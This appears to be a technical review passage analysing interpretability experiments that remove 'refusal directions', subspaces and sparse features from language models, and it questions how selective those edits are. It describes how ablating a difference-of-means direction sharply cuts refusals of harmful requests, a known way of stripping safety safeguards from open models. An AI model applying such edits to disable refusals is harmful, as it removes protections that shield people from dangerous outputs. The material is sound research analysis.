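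This bias matters most for values just below the limit of 0.1. The chosen directions for Gemma 7B and Llama-2 13B had averages of 0.091 and 0.092, so fresh prompts could easily give a value above the limit. This is much less likely for Qwen 14B, whose average was 0.014. The selection rule may also favour values near the limit. If the candidates that suppress refusal most strongly also tend to disturb harmless prompts more, the strongest candidate that passes will often be one that only just passes.

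The harmless prompts were also an easy test, because the filtered set left out those the model seemed likely to refuse. A direction could pass this test even if removing it changed the answers to prompts that the model was close to refusing.

The filter is still reasonable, because a selective edit shouldn't disturb harmless prompts. The filtered values support the claim that some candidate passes the test on these 32 prompts, but they don't show that differences of means are selective in general. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find the direction. Testing whether the chosen direction is selective requires prompts and tasks that weren't used to choose it.

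### Side effects outside the selection prompts

Arditi and colleagues compared the edited and original models on several standard benchmarks. On general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, the edited models lost less than one percentage point on average, and most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, losing 2.0 points on the knowledge test MMLU and 6.3 on the mathematics test GSM8K.

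Accuracy on TruthfulQA, by contrast, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. This benchmark tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. If a fall and a rise were equally likely for each model, the chance of 13 falls would be 1 in 8,192. That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence because models from the same family aren't independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to noise.

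The researchers point out that TruthfulQA has categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse. One of their example questions assumes that the government is hiding the truth about alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the assumption, while the edited model offered reasons for the supposed secrecy. The question isn't harmful, and neither model refused it. Either the direction represents something besides refusal, or challenging a false premise involves some of the same internal processes as refusing. In either case, removing the direction changed more than whether the model refuses harmful requests.

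The paper reports the loss after two edits that had nearly the same effect on refusal. One removed the direction, and the other subtracted the full difference between the harmful and harmless averages from every activation. In Llama-3 8B, both reduced the share of answers with refusal phrases to 1%. But on answers that the original model had written to harmless instructions, removal raised the average loss from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. This supports the idea that removal partly limits its own effect on harmless activations, whereas subtraction moves them as far as harmful ones.

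It doesn't show that the remaining side effect is zero. Loss on this text rose in all 13 models after removal, by as much as 0.068 in Yi 34B. Some rise is almost unavoidable because the original model generated the text from its own most likely words, so nearly any change to the model would make the text less likely. On scraped web text, the changes in loss were small, ranging from −0.017 to +0.027.

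The same paper gives a reason to expect some side effects. A base model, which hasn't yet been trained into a chat model, generally doesn't refuse harmful requests. Yet when the researchers compared the activations of four base models with refusal directions taken from the corresponding chat models, the cosine similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The direction must therefore carry some information about the prompt that was there before refusal training. Other parts of the model may use this information for things other than refusal, and removing the direction takes it away from them too.

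### Benign refusals that start at zero

Maskey and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated the direction from harmful prompts that the model refused and benign prompts that it answered, then used GPT-4o to judge whether each new response was a refusal.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful prompts | 68% | 20% |
| Refusals of benign prompts | 0% | 0% |

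The paper also gives an attack success rate, which rose from 32% to 80%. These figures are exactly 100% minus the refusal rates, so they add no evidence about what the answers contained.

The second row is weak evidence of selectivity because a refusal rate that starts at 0% cannot fall. The row would look the same if the edit had reduced the model's inclination to refuse every benign prompt by as much as it did for harmful prompts. The result rules out a large increase in benign refusals, but there was little reason to expect one.

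A second experiment in the same paper avoids this floor effect because the model refused 55% of the tasks before the edit. These were benign tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a sentence with alarming wording.

| | Before removal | After removal | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful prompts | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
| Refusals of borderline prompts | 55% | 25% | 30 points |

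The removal that left the refusal rate on plainly benign prompts at 0% cut refusals of borderline prompts by more than half, a fall of 30 percentage points. That fall is a side effect if the goal is to change only the response to harmful requests. Even if the goal is to reduce over-refusal, the edit removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. The edit was therefore far from selective between harmful and borderline prompts.

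Maskey and colleagues divide the 30-point fall in over-refusals by the 45-point fall in correct refusals to get a suppression ratio of 0.67, and conclude that removal suppresses correct refusals more than over-refusals. The experiment is good evidence that removal affects borderline prompts, but weaker evidence that it affects them less than harmful ones. The dataset for these tasks contained 48 over-refusal samples and 75 harmful-refusal samples, and the paper reports single runs. If the rates came from all of these samples and every answer that changed went from refusal to compliance, the 15-point gap between the two falls would have a standard error of about 9 points and a 95% interval from about −2 to 32.

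The paper also compares this removal with an edit that accounts for the task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. That edit reduced over-refusals from 55% to 0% and refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 30%. It came closer to the paper's aim of correcting over-refusal but still removed more than half of the correct refusals.

The paper reports these before-and-after rates only for Llama-3.1-8B, though it repeats its geometric analysis in Gemma-3-4B and a Qwen model. On a larger set of 12 tasks, the cosine similarity between the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. If behaviour follows this geometry, removing the harmful-refusal direction should affect over-refusal even more in Gemma than in Llama.

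### Eleven directions for different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A request may be incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or assume the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculates a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

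The paper's main test uses 200 prompts in four pools of 50: harmful prompts that the model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, benign prompts that it refused and benign prompts that it answered. The refusal rate therefore starts at 50% for both harmful and benign prompts. After each edit, WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, classified the edited model's responses.

Adding the directions raised both rates together. The table gives the lowest and highest rate across the 11 directions, at one strength per model.

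| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Qwen-7B | 50–97% | 47–100% |

Of the 33 combinations of model and direction, 32 raised both refusal rates. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left the rates at 50% and 47%. Accuracy, meaning the share of harmful prompts refused and benign prompts answered, stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% throughout. A model that refuses everything would score 50%, so the added refusals were no better targeted than a blanket refusal. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced. Some produced moral objections, and others produced statements that the model is not a human or did not understand.

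These results don't settle whether removing a direction is selective, because addition pushes harmful and benign prompts equally far and removal doesn't.

The paper's ablation table shows how often removing each direction turned a refusal of a harmful prompt into something other than a refusal.

| Source of the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety requests (WildGuardMix) | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
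| Over-refused safe prompts (XSTest) | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Requests that treat the model as human (CoCoNot) | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests (CoCoNot) | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Indeterminate requests (CoCoNot) | 2.6% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe requests (CoCoNot) | 59.5% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported requests (CoCoNot) | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Hate speech (SORRY-Bench) | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
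| Crime (SORRY-Bench) | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Inappropriate topics (SORRY-Bench) | 2.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Unqualified advice (SORRY-Bench) | 8.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The last row also shows the effect of removing a single direction, but this one was calculated from prompts sampled across all 11 categories. Removing it reversed most refusals in every model, while removing the directions from individual categories reversed far fewer, especially in Gemma. One likely explanation is that a direction from one category combines a part common to many refusals with parts specific to its topic and style, and that the specific parts partly cancel out when the categories are mixed. The result fits the earlier finding that removing one direction can suppress most refusals, even though different kinds of refusal have different directions. How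 well this works depends heavily on which prompts researchers use to find the direction.

In Llama, removing any one of the directions, including those for incomplete and unsupported requests, reversed at least 14% of refusals. Some of this effect may come from removing any direction at all, but the table has no random direction as a baseline. The test also includes only prompts that the unedited model refused, so any disturbance can turn some refusals into answers, and the refusal rate can only fall.

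The table has no benign column either, so it shows how strongly each edit works but not how selectively. The paper's text reports that removing the direction for core safety requests reduced refusals of benign prompts towards zero. This is the clearest sign in the paper that removal, like addition, affects harmful and benign prompts together. Refusal rates in the CoCoNot categories unrelated to safety stayed higher, at roughly 30% to 50% after the edit. Removal was therefore somewhat selective between kinds of refusal, but it still affected benign prompts that the model had mistaken for harmful ones.

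This account is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table, where removing the core safety direction reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of harmful refusals. Different test prompts may partly explain the discrepancy. Fifty prompts can only give percentages in steps of 2 points, so the table, which has values such as 0.4% and 1.3%, must come from a larger pool. A table of refusal rates for all four pools, before and after each removal, would show how to reconcile the two results.

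### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before its final answer. It can decide whether to refuse anywhere in that chain, whereas an ordinary chat model has to decide when it writes its first word. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied where this decision happens in Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs).

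The researchers first tested whether the chain of thought affects the model's decision to refuse or comply. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. StrongREJECT, an automated evaluator, scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Answers that followed the same chain of thought varied much less than answers to the same prompt across all chains. Part of the decision therefore happens after the prompt ends, and a direction calculated from the prompt's last tokens may miss it. So the researchers calculated one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The two generally had low cosine similarity.

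Removing either direction increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. On 24 prompts that every model had consistently refused, average scores after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. The large standard deviations (0.28 to 0.49) suggest that many answers scored near one end of the scale or the other.

On the full test set of 487 prompts, the edit looks more successful. In GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 3.5% or 7.0%, depending on the direction. How refusals are counted may explain much of the difference. This measure averages the scores of all answers to a prompt and counts a refusal only when the average is below 0.4. A model can therefore have a low refusal rate and still refuse nearly half the time. If it refuses a prompt 12 times out of 25 and complies fully the other 13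 times, the average is 0.52, and the prompt counts as not refused.

Broken outputs also affect the averages. With the direction from the end of the prompt removed, 39.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs on the 24 prompts were incomplete, compared with 2.4% before the edit. Some of its chains of thought went into endless loops or became gibberish. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave incomplete outputs a score of 0, which avoids exaggerating compliance but scores a breakdown the same as a refusal. The average for this edit was 0.56. If about 40% of the outputs count as 0, the completed ones must have averaged about 0.94. The edited model therefore nearly always complied when it finished an answer, and incomplete outputs, more than refusals, lowered the average.

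The researchers measured side effects on three benign reasoning benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and a small version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The edited models did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms. A loss in that range would take a model from 60% accuracy to between 57% and 42%. Some individual differences may be noise, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and a relative loss of 10% for a model that solves 18 of them is about two problems. But if rises and falls were equally likely, 12 independent comparisons would produce 10 or more falls only about 2% of the time.

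Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in reasoning models is less cleanly separable from general abilities. This may be right, but part of the larger side effect could come from their looser selection of directions. They chose each layer by how much its direction increased compliance while most outputs remained coherent and complete. The earlier experiment also rejected directions with a high KL divergence on harmless prompts. Applying the same filter to both kinds of model would separate the two explanations.

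The length of the output could also matter. Suppose an edit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing the model at each token. The chance of a derailment is 2% over a 200-token answer, but 63% over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. An edit that looks harmless on short answers could therefore cause large losses on long ones. Removing random directions from the same reasoning models would show whether the losses depend on the refusal direction or whether removing any direction would cause similar losses in long reasoning.

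### A limit on removing one direction

Researchers could try to reduce these side effects by finding a better direction or changing the strength of the edit. Dang and Ngo derive a limit on what this can achieve when the edit comes after the last layer. After that layer, the model only rescales the activation to a fixed size and applies a linear map to give each token a score, called a logit. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

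Let h be the activation, u the direction and s the strength of the edit, so that h′ = h − s(u·h)u. A strength of 1 removes the component exactly, and a higher strength reverses its sign. The logits after the edit are

new logits = τ × (old logits − s × √d × cos(h, u) × f)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the activation. Applying the model's final linear map to u gives f, a fixed list with one number per token. The factor τ corrects for the change in the activation's length. It is positive and the same for every token, so it never changes which token ranks first.

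Because the final map is linear, subtracting a multiple of u from the activation subtracts the same multiple of f from the logits. The model first rescales the activation, so the size of this subtraction depends on the share of the activation that lies along u, which is the cosine, and not on the absolute size of the component. The direction alone determines which tokens gain or lose. Dang and Ngo checked the formula against eight models, and it predicted the first token after the edit for 96.1% of prompts.

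An example with made-up numbers shows why strength can't make up for a poor direction. Suppose that on a harmful prompt, the usual first word of a refusal leads the best alternative by 3 logits, and that the edit lowers this lead by 10 × s × cosine for both of the directions below.

| Direction | Cosine, harmful prompt | Cosine, benign prompt | Strength | Shift on harmful prompt | Shift on benign prompt |
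|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Removing direction A changes the first word of the answer to the harmful prompt and shifts the benign prompt's logits only slightly. Removing direction B changes that first word at strength 4 but not at strength 1, and strength 4 also makes the shift on the benign prompt four times as large. The answer to the benign prompt will then start differently if the affected words were within 2 logits of each other. For direction B, the ratio between the shifts on the two prompts is 2 to 1 at every strength, because it depends only on the cosines.

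The limit follows from applying this reasoning to every possible direction. Suppose harmful prompts have only a small component along any direction that has little effect on benign prompts. Such a direction needs a high strength to affect harmful prompts, and that strength magnifies its small effect on benign ones. Every other direction already affects benign prompts substantially. Under these conditions, no choice of direction and strength removes the behaviour without side effects.

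The last step assumes that the benign components are small but not zero. If a direction were exactly perpendicular to every benign activation, the edit would leave benign prompts unchanged at any strength, and a high strength could make up for a small component on harmful prompts. Benign activations probably vary too much for such a direction to exist. Dang and Ngo adjusted the direction in Llama-3.2-3B so that its cosine with benign activations averaged zero. The edit still substantially changed 26% of the model's answers to ordinary requests, down from 44% with the standard direction. Even when the average is zero, many individual prompts have positive or negative components, and the edit changes all of those.

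The limit applies only to removing one direction after the last layer, where the activation is then only rescaled and passed through the final linear map. The experiments described above remove directions throughout the model or at earlier layers, so later layers process the edited activation nonlinearly. Those layers could amplify a small change to a harmful prompt's activation and shrink a similar change to a benign prompt's, or do the reverse. The formula doesn't describe either case. It also doesn't cover edits that apply only to certain prompts or that remove several directions at once.

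The limit applies to a behaviour only if no direction has a large component on the behaviour's own prompts and a small one on benign prompts. Dang and Ngo suggest that refusal and emotional tone might differ on this condition, because whether a model refuses is determined within a few tokens, while tone is spread over a whole text. Researchers can check the condition for a particular model before generating any text, by measuring how strongly harmful prompts project onto directions along which benign prompts have only small components.

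## Experiments that remove learned subspaces and sparse features

Dang and Ngo's limit covers the removal of a single direction, so an edit that removes several at once might still be more selective. Geometry alone doesn't promise this. If the removed directions are orthonormal, the squared distance that an activation h moves is the sum of its squared components:

‖h − h′‖² = (v₁·h)² + (v₂·h)² + … + (vₖ·h)²

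No term can be negative, so adding a direction never reduces the disturbance to a benign activation. Doing so can still improve selectivity if harmful activations have a much larger component along the new direction than benign ones. The following example uses made-up components for one harmful and one benign activation.

| Direction added | Harmful component | Benign component | Squared distance, harmful | Squared distance, benign | Ratio |
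|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| v₂ | 2 | 0.2 | 13 | 1.04 | 12.5 |
| v₃ | 0.5 | 1 | 13.25 | 2.04 | 6.5 |

Removing the second direction, v₂, makes the edit more selective. Also removing the third nearly doubles the disturbance to the benign activation but barely increases the effect on the harmful one. Removing more directions therefore improves selectivity only if the method for choosing them finds directions like v₂.

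### Sparse autoencoders that learn subspaces

An ordinary SAE gives each feature one direction, which doesn't represent some concepts well. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the names of the months form a ring in calendar order. Suppose the months are equally spaced on a circle and an experimenter removes the direction that points to January. This reduces January and July, which is on the opposite side, to zero. February keeps half its length, and April and October don't change because they are at right angles to the removed direction. To remove every month, the experimenter has to remove the plane that contains the circle.

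An SAE can also spread such a ring over many features, each of which responds to a small part of it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) address this problem, called feature splitting, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They selected 77 features of an existing Mistral-7B SAE that responded to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the total activation in that set. Deleting even a dozen of these features would leave much of the concept in place.

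The paper gives two reasons why splitting happens. The first is a counting argument. Suppose a concept occupies d dimensions, but the SAE may use only k features at a time to represent it, with k smaller than d. To reconstruct every activation of length t with an error of at most ε, the number of features N has to satisfy

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. For a six-dimensional concept and one active feature, halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by 2⁵, or 32. Once k reaches d, the problem disappears, because d perpendicular directions can reconstruct everything exactly.

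The second reason is that many SAEs keep their features sparse with a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths. With two perpendicular features, representing the point (3, 3) takes a strength of 3 from each, or 6 in total. An extra feature along the diagonal could represent the same point with a strength of about 4.24. Using the extra feature therefore lowers the penalty, even though the first two could already represent every point in the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this for SAEs with this penalty, but not for those that enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

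Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative replaces single features with groups of several directions. A group's output for an activation is a short vector instead of one number. The network keeps the groups with the longest vectors and sets the others to zero. The Mistral-7B version has 4,096 groups of eight directions each, with ten groups active at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi selected eight groups in the same way as the 77 features, and two of them supplied 67% of the eight groups' combined response to month names.

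Grouping also reduces a related fault called absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for month names might not activate on "March" because a separate "March" feature does. Deleting the month feature would then miss March. In a comparison on GPT-2 with dictionaries of equal size, one measure of absorption across ten families of concepts was 23.9% with groups and 46.4% with the best ordinary SAE. For refusal, absorption would mean that the model still refuses some harmful prompts after the edit. The edit would then look narrow because it missed part of its target, which isn't the same as sparing benign prompts.

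A group can contain more dimensions than are needed to represent its concept. The training objective penalizes these extra dimensions, but the penalty worked only partly in a test on artificial activations with known features. Groups that represented one-dimensional features had an average effective rank (the number of dimensions that carry most of a group's output) of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it. Even with the penalty, removing such a group would delete about three dimensions too many, and other signals may use them.

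### Removing months and weekdays

Dalili and Mahdavi used the names of months and weekdays to test how selective the removal of a group is in Mistral-7B. To find the month group, they scored every token by the length of the vector that each group's encoder produced for it. They then chose the group whose scores best separated month names from other tokens, as measured by AUC. They used 150 examples of each name and 20,000 other tokens from ordinary text, and kept "May" and "March" only where the word was part of a date. They found the weekday group the same way.

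Each test prompt named a month or weekday in one sentence and then repeated the sentence up to the point where the name would come again, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". The researchers edited the activation at the name, then measured the total probability that the model gave to names of that kind as the next token.

| | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 86.1% | 90.0% |
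| After removing the concept's own group | 40.9% | 45.2% |

Removing the group with the second-highest AUC for the same concept had almost no effect. Neither did removing the group for the other concept. Removing the month group barely changed the probability of weekday names, and vice versa. This is better evidence of selectivity than most refusal experiments offer, because each edit affects its own target and spares a closely related one. All the groups have the same number of directions, and the researchers chose the groups on text separate from the test prompts.

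The comparison between the two concepts is a weak test, though, because a sentence about Monday contains no month and the month group probably has little to remove there. The benign prompts in many refusal experiments are easy for the same reason. A harder test would use sentences that name both a weekday and a month, and check whether the model could still repeat one after losing the other. The control with the second-highest AUC is more informative, because the researchers chose that group for its response to the names in the test sentences.

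The removal was selective, but about half of the original probability survived the edit in both cases. The wording may account for some of this, since a phrase like "the class meets on" makes a weekday likely even if the model has no access to the earlier name. The model may also have copied information about the name to later tokens before the edited layer, or stored some of it in other groups.

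The same test would be harder to apply to refusal. This experiment aimed to change the probability of a month name, but a refusal experiment aims to change what the model writes, and next-token probability is only a proxy for that. The experimenters also knew which token carried the month name. A harmful request may have no single word that makes it harmful, so it is less obvious where to edit.

The method for choosing groups would carry over better, because it uses the length of a group's vector, which is also how far projection would move a prompt's activation. Length ignores sign. Suppose every harmful prompt has a component of 3 along some direction and every benign prompt has a component of −3. A linear classifier would separate the two perfectly, but an AUC based on length would be 0.5 because the lengths are equal. That low value would be a useful warning, since removing the direction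 would move both kinds of prompt equally far. The refusal direction that Dang and Ngo measured in Llama-3.2-3B comes close to this case.

A high AUC isn't enough to pick a group. Two groups ranked first and second out of 4,096 at detecting the names, but removing them showed that the model's predictions depended on the first and hardly at all on the second.

### Removing one category of refusal

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested whether different categories of refusal are separable, as months and weekdays turned out to be. They wrote matched prompts for five categories: harmful requests, copyright, sexual content, deceptive or malicious requests, and requests against policy. They tested six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

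Within each category, the researchers paired prompts that should lead to refusal with prompts that should lead to compliance. They centred the differences between the paired activations and used the first two principal components as the category's subspace. They then removed one category's subspace from the activations and measured how this changed the model's decisions on prompts from every category. They scored each decision by a margin, the log-probability of a fixed refusing response minus that of a fixed complying one, so these results have the same weaknesses as other log-probability proxies.

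Removing the subspace for one category often affected other categories as much as the category itself. How far the effects spread depended on which subspace was removed. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests or for requests against policy changed the margins of many other categories, while removing the subspace for harmful requests or sexual content had a more local effect.

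This spread is not a problem if the aim is to remove all refusal. But removing a two-dimensional subspace is not a reliable way to make a model stop refusing copyright requests, for example, while still refusing malicious ones. The comparison between categories also doesn't show how the removal affects answers to ordinary benign prompts.

### Why overlap is a poor guide to side effects

An obvious way to predict these side effects is to measure how much two subspaces have in common before removing either. Sharma and colleagues do this with principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of two k-dimensional subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular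 values σᵢ of the matrix AᵀB, and the overlap is the average of their squares:

overlap(A, B) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / k

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two random two-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, so an overlap far above the random level can still be small.

Because the overlap averages the squared cosines, it can be the same for pairs of subspaces that are arranged differently. Suppose A contains the first two coordinate axes and B contains the first and third. They share one axis, so the cosines are 1 and 0 and the overlap is 0.5. If B instead meets A at 45 degrees in both dimensions, both squared cosines are 0.5 and the overlap is again 0.5. In this second case, removing A takes away half the squared length of every activation in B. In the first, it removes an activation along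 the shared axis completely and leaves one along the third axis untouched, so the effect on a behaviour depends on which of these axes the model uses.

In the experiments, high overlap between two categories showed that they could affect each other, but it didn't reliably predict how strongly. Some pairs with high overlap barely interacted, and some with low overlap interacted strongly. Overlap also can't explain why category A's effect on B differed from B's effect on A, because overlap(A, B) always equals overlap(B, A).

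Sharma and colleagues therefore added a second measure, decision coupling. They pooled the differences from all the categories and found the two principal components that correlated most strongly with the margin. These components span the "decision subspace". A category is strongly coupled if the angle between its subspace and the decision subspace is small. More strongly coupled categories often had larger effects on others, and the largest effects occurred mainly where overlap and coupling were both high.

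A simplified model shows why both measures should matter. Suppose the margin is a linear function of the activation, w·h. Removing a direction a from an activation h then changes the margin by

−(a·h)(w·a)

The first factor measures how much of the direction the prompt's activation contains, and the second measures how strongly the model's decision depends on that direction. The effect is zero if either factor is zero.

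Suppose the prompts in two categories have activations 5a and 5b, where a·b = 0.5, w·a = 2 and w·b = 0.2. The overlap is (a·b)² = 0.25 in both directions.

| Direction removed | Change in margin, first category | Change in margin, second category |
|---|---|---|
| a | −10 | −5 |
| b | −0.5 | −1 |

Removing direction a affects the second category ten times as much as removing direction b affects the first. It even affects the second category more than removing that category's own direction does. The overlap doesn't indicate the sign of the effect either, because it squares the cosines. If a·b were −0.5, the overlap would still be 0.25, but removing a would raise the second category's margin by 5 and make the model more likely to refuse.

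Real models are not linear, and the evidence for decision coupling is weaker than this example may suggest. The decision subspace consists of the directions that correlate best with the margin, so removing directions close to it was already likely to change the margin, though not guaranteed to.

The method may also understate how well overlap predicts the effects, because Sharma and colleagues compared one set of subspaces and removed another. They took the decision subspace out of the differences before calculating overlap, because all the categories share a signal for refusing or complying that would otherwise make them look alike. For the interventions, however, they used the original subspaces, which still contained that signal. Suppose one category's original subspace contains a shared decision direction and a direction for copyright, and another's contains the same decision direction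 and a perpendicular one for sexual content. The overlap is zero once the decision direction is taken out. But removing the first category's original subspace also deletes the decision direction from prompts in the second, so it can have a large effect on them. This could explain some of the strong effects between pairs with low overlap.

Another analysis in the paper links the effects between categories to components that their subspaces share, which supports this reading. An experimenter could test this reading directly by removing only the category-specific part of a subspace and leaving the decision directions alone. If the effects on other categories shrank while the intended effect remained, it would be possible to control categories separately. If both shrank, the category-specific part would have little influence on whether the model refuses.

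Centring subtracts the mean difference, which is the direction that Arditi and colleagues removed from models. The two-dimensional subspaces therefore describe how the differences vary between pairs, and need not contain the usual refusal direction. The results show that these subspaces have wide effects, but a subspace built around the mean difference might behave differently.

### How many directions to remove

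Sharma and colleagues chose two dimensions partly because removing more increased the effects on other behaviours. Wang and colleagues studied the number of dimensions more systematically, defining the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce it by addition and suppress it by removal. Each extra direction should strengthen both effects until this number is reached, after which more directions should make little difference.

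The researchers compared subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B for two kinds of refusal. The first was the model's own refusal of harmful requests. The second was refusal in general, such as declining a question about nuclear fusion when instructed to refuse everything. They built the subspaces for general refusal from refusing and helpful responses to the same harmless question, which avoids mixing refusal with the topic of harmful prompts.

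One direction was enough to control the first kind in both models. Principal component analysis, singular value decomposition, and clustering all found directions that gave comparable control. The clustering method groups the differences between pairs and uses each cluster's average as a direction, so with a single cluster it is the difference of means. For refusal in general, even five dimensions didn't give reliable control.

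The result for harmful requests shows that removing one direction is enough to change the behaviour, which is what matters for a selective edit. It doesn't show that the model represents refusal in one dimension. If removing the first direction already stops nearly all refusals, removing a second can't reduce them much further, whether or not the second direction also carries information about refusal. Removing more directions can only move benign activations more.

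Iterative nullspace projection can remove many more dimensions than are needed to stop refusals, because it continues until a new classifier can't distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. These prompts also differ in topic and vocabulary, so the procedure may continue long after the refusals have stopped, deleting information that refusal doesn't depend on. This stopping rule suits someone who wants to hide a property from linear classifiers, but it is a poor guide to how much to remove when the aim is to change one behaviour.

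Removing three or five directions from Qwen2.5-3B also made its answers less coherent. Five dimensions are only about 0.24% of the 2,048 in the model's residual stream, so the damage probably comes from what these directions encode rather than how many were removed. The leading components of a set of differences are the directions along which activations vary most, and the model may use them for much more than refusal.

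The study's main score counts only coherent answers as successes, so it doesn't distinguish refusals from incoherent answers. If 40 of 50 prompts get a coherent answer, the score is 80% whether the model refused the other ten or answered them with nonsense. Refusals would mean the edit was too weak, whereas nonsense would mean it damaged the model, and removing a larger subspace would probably do more damage. Wang and colleagues also report the share of incoherent answers, so readers can tell which failure occurred.

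Each of the four test sets for removal had 50 prompts, with three answers to each. For a rate near 50%, the standard error would be between 4 and 7 percentage points, depending on how similar the three answers to a prompt were. Control could therefore still improve by several points after the first direction, despite claims that it stops improving, though there is less room for a gain when the rate is already near 100%.

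None of the four sets contains a harmless request without an instruction to refuse, so the study can't show how removal affects ordinary answers. It does provide some evidence about whether removal is selective between kinds of refusal. The subspaces that suppressed refusals of harmful requests only partly controlled refusals that followed from an instruction. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the safety directions don't fully capture refusal. This partial control is desirable for someone trying to remove only safety refusals, because a model that declines a request when told to is following instructions correctly.

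### Sparse features in two vision-language models

Editing SAE features might be more precise than projecting out directions, because it changes only the tokens where those features are active. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They used two models that take both images and text, the 7-billion-parameter safety model LlavaGuard and the general model Qwen3.5-9B.

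The edits targeted implicit toxicity, which is harm that arises only when an image and a text that each look harmless alone are combined. They were meant to suppress a harmful signal, whereas removing refusal suppresses a safeguard. The measurement problem is the same, because a good edit should change the target and leave behavior on benign inputs unchanged.

Park and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer of each model and ranked its features by an interaction score, which should be high for features that respond to the combination of image and text and low for those that respond to only one of them. For each implicitly toxic example, they took a feature's strength on the image and text together, subtracted its strength on the image alone and on the text alone, and added its average strength on benign pairs. The score is the average absolute value of this result over all the toxic examples.

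The score doesn't measure whether the model relies on the feature for benign inputs. Suppose one feature has a strength of 4 on toxic image-text pairs and 0 on everything else. Its score is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. Another has a strength of 4 on any image-text pair, toxic or benign, and 0 on either an image or text alone. Its score is 4 − 0 − 0 + 4 = 8. The second feature ranks higher, although deleting it would also change how the model processes every benign pair.

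Something similar may have happened with feature 8180 in LlavaGuard, which came first in one of the rankings. Editing it suppressed the toxicity signal, but the model also stopped classifying the benign inputs as benign. Other choices in the same model worked better.

| Edit | LlavaGuard | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked sparse features | Feature 8180 suppresses the signal but damages benign inputs | The top one or two leave the signal nearly unchanged |
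| Sparse features chosen by the effect of editing them | Suppress the signal and preserve benign inputs | No comparable selective edit found |
| Dense directions | The mean difference suppresses the signal and preserves benign inputs | Suppress the signal only while damaging benign inputs |

A dense direction, such as the difference of means, uses all the coordinates of the activation. In LlavaGuard, the difference of means could also suppress the target without damaging benign inputs, so sparse features weren't necessary for selectivity. In Qwen3.5, neither method was selective. The two models differ in training and purpose, and Park and colleagues don't attribute the contrast to any one cause. Still, the contrast makes a selective edit in one model poor evidence that the same method will be selective in another.

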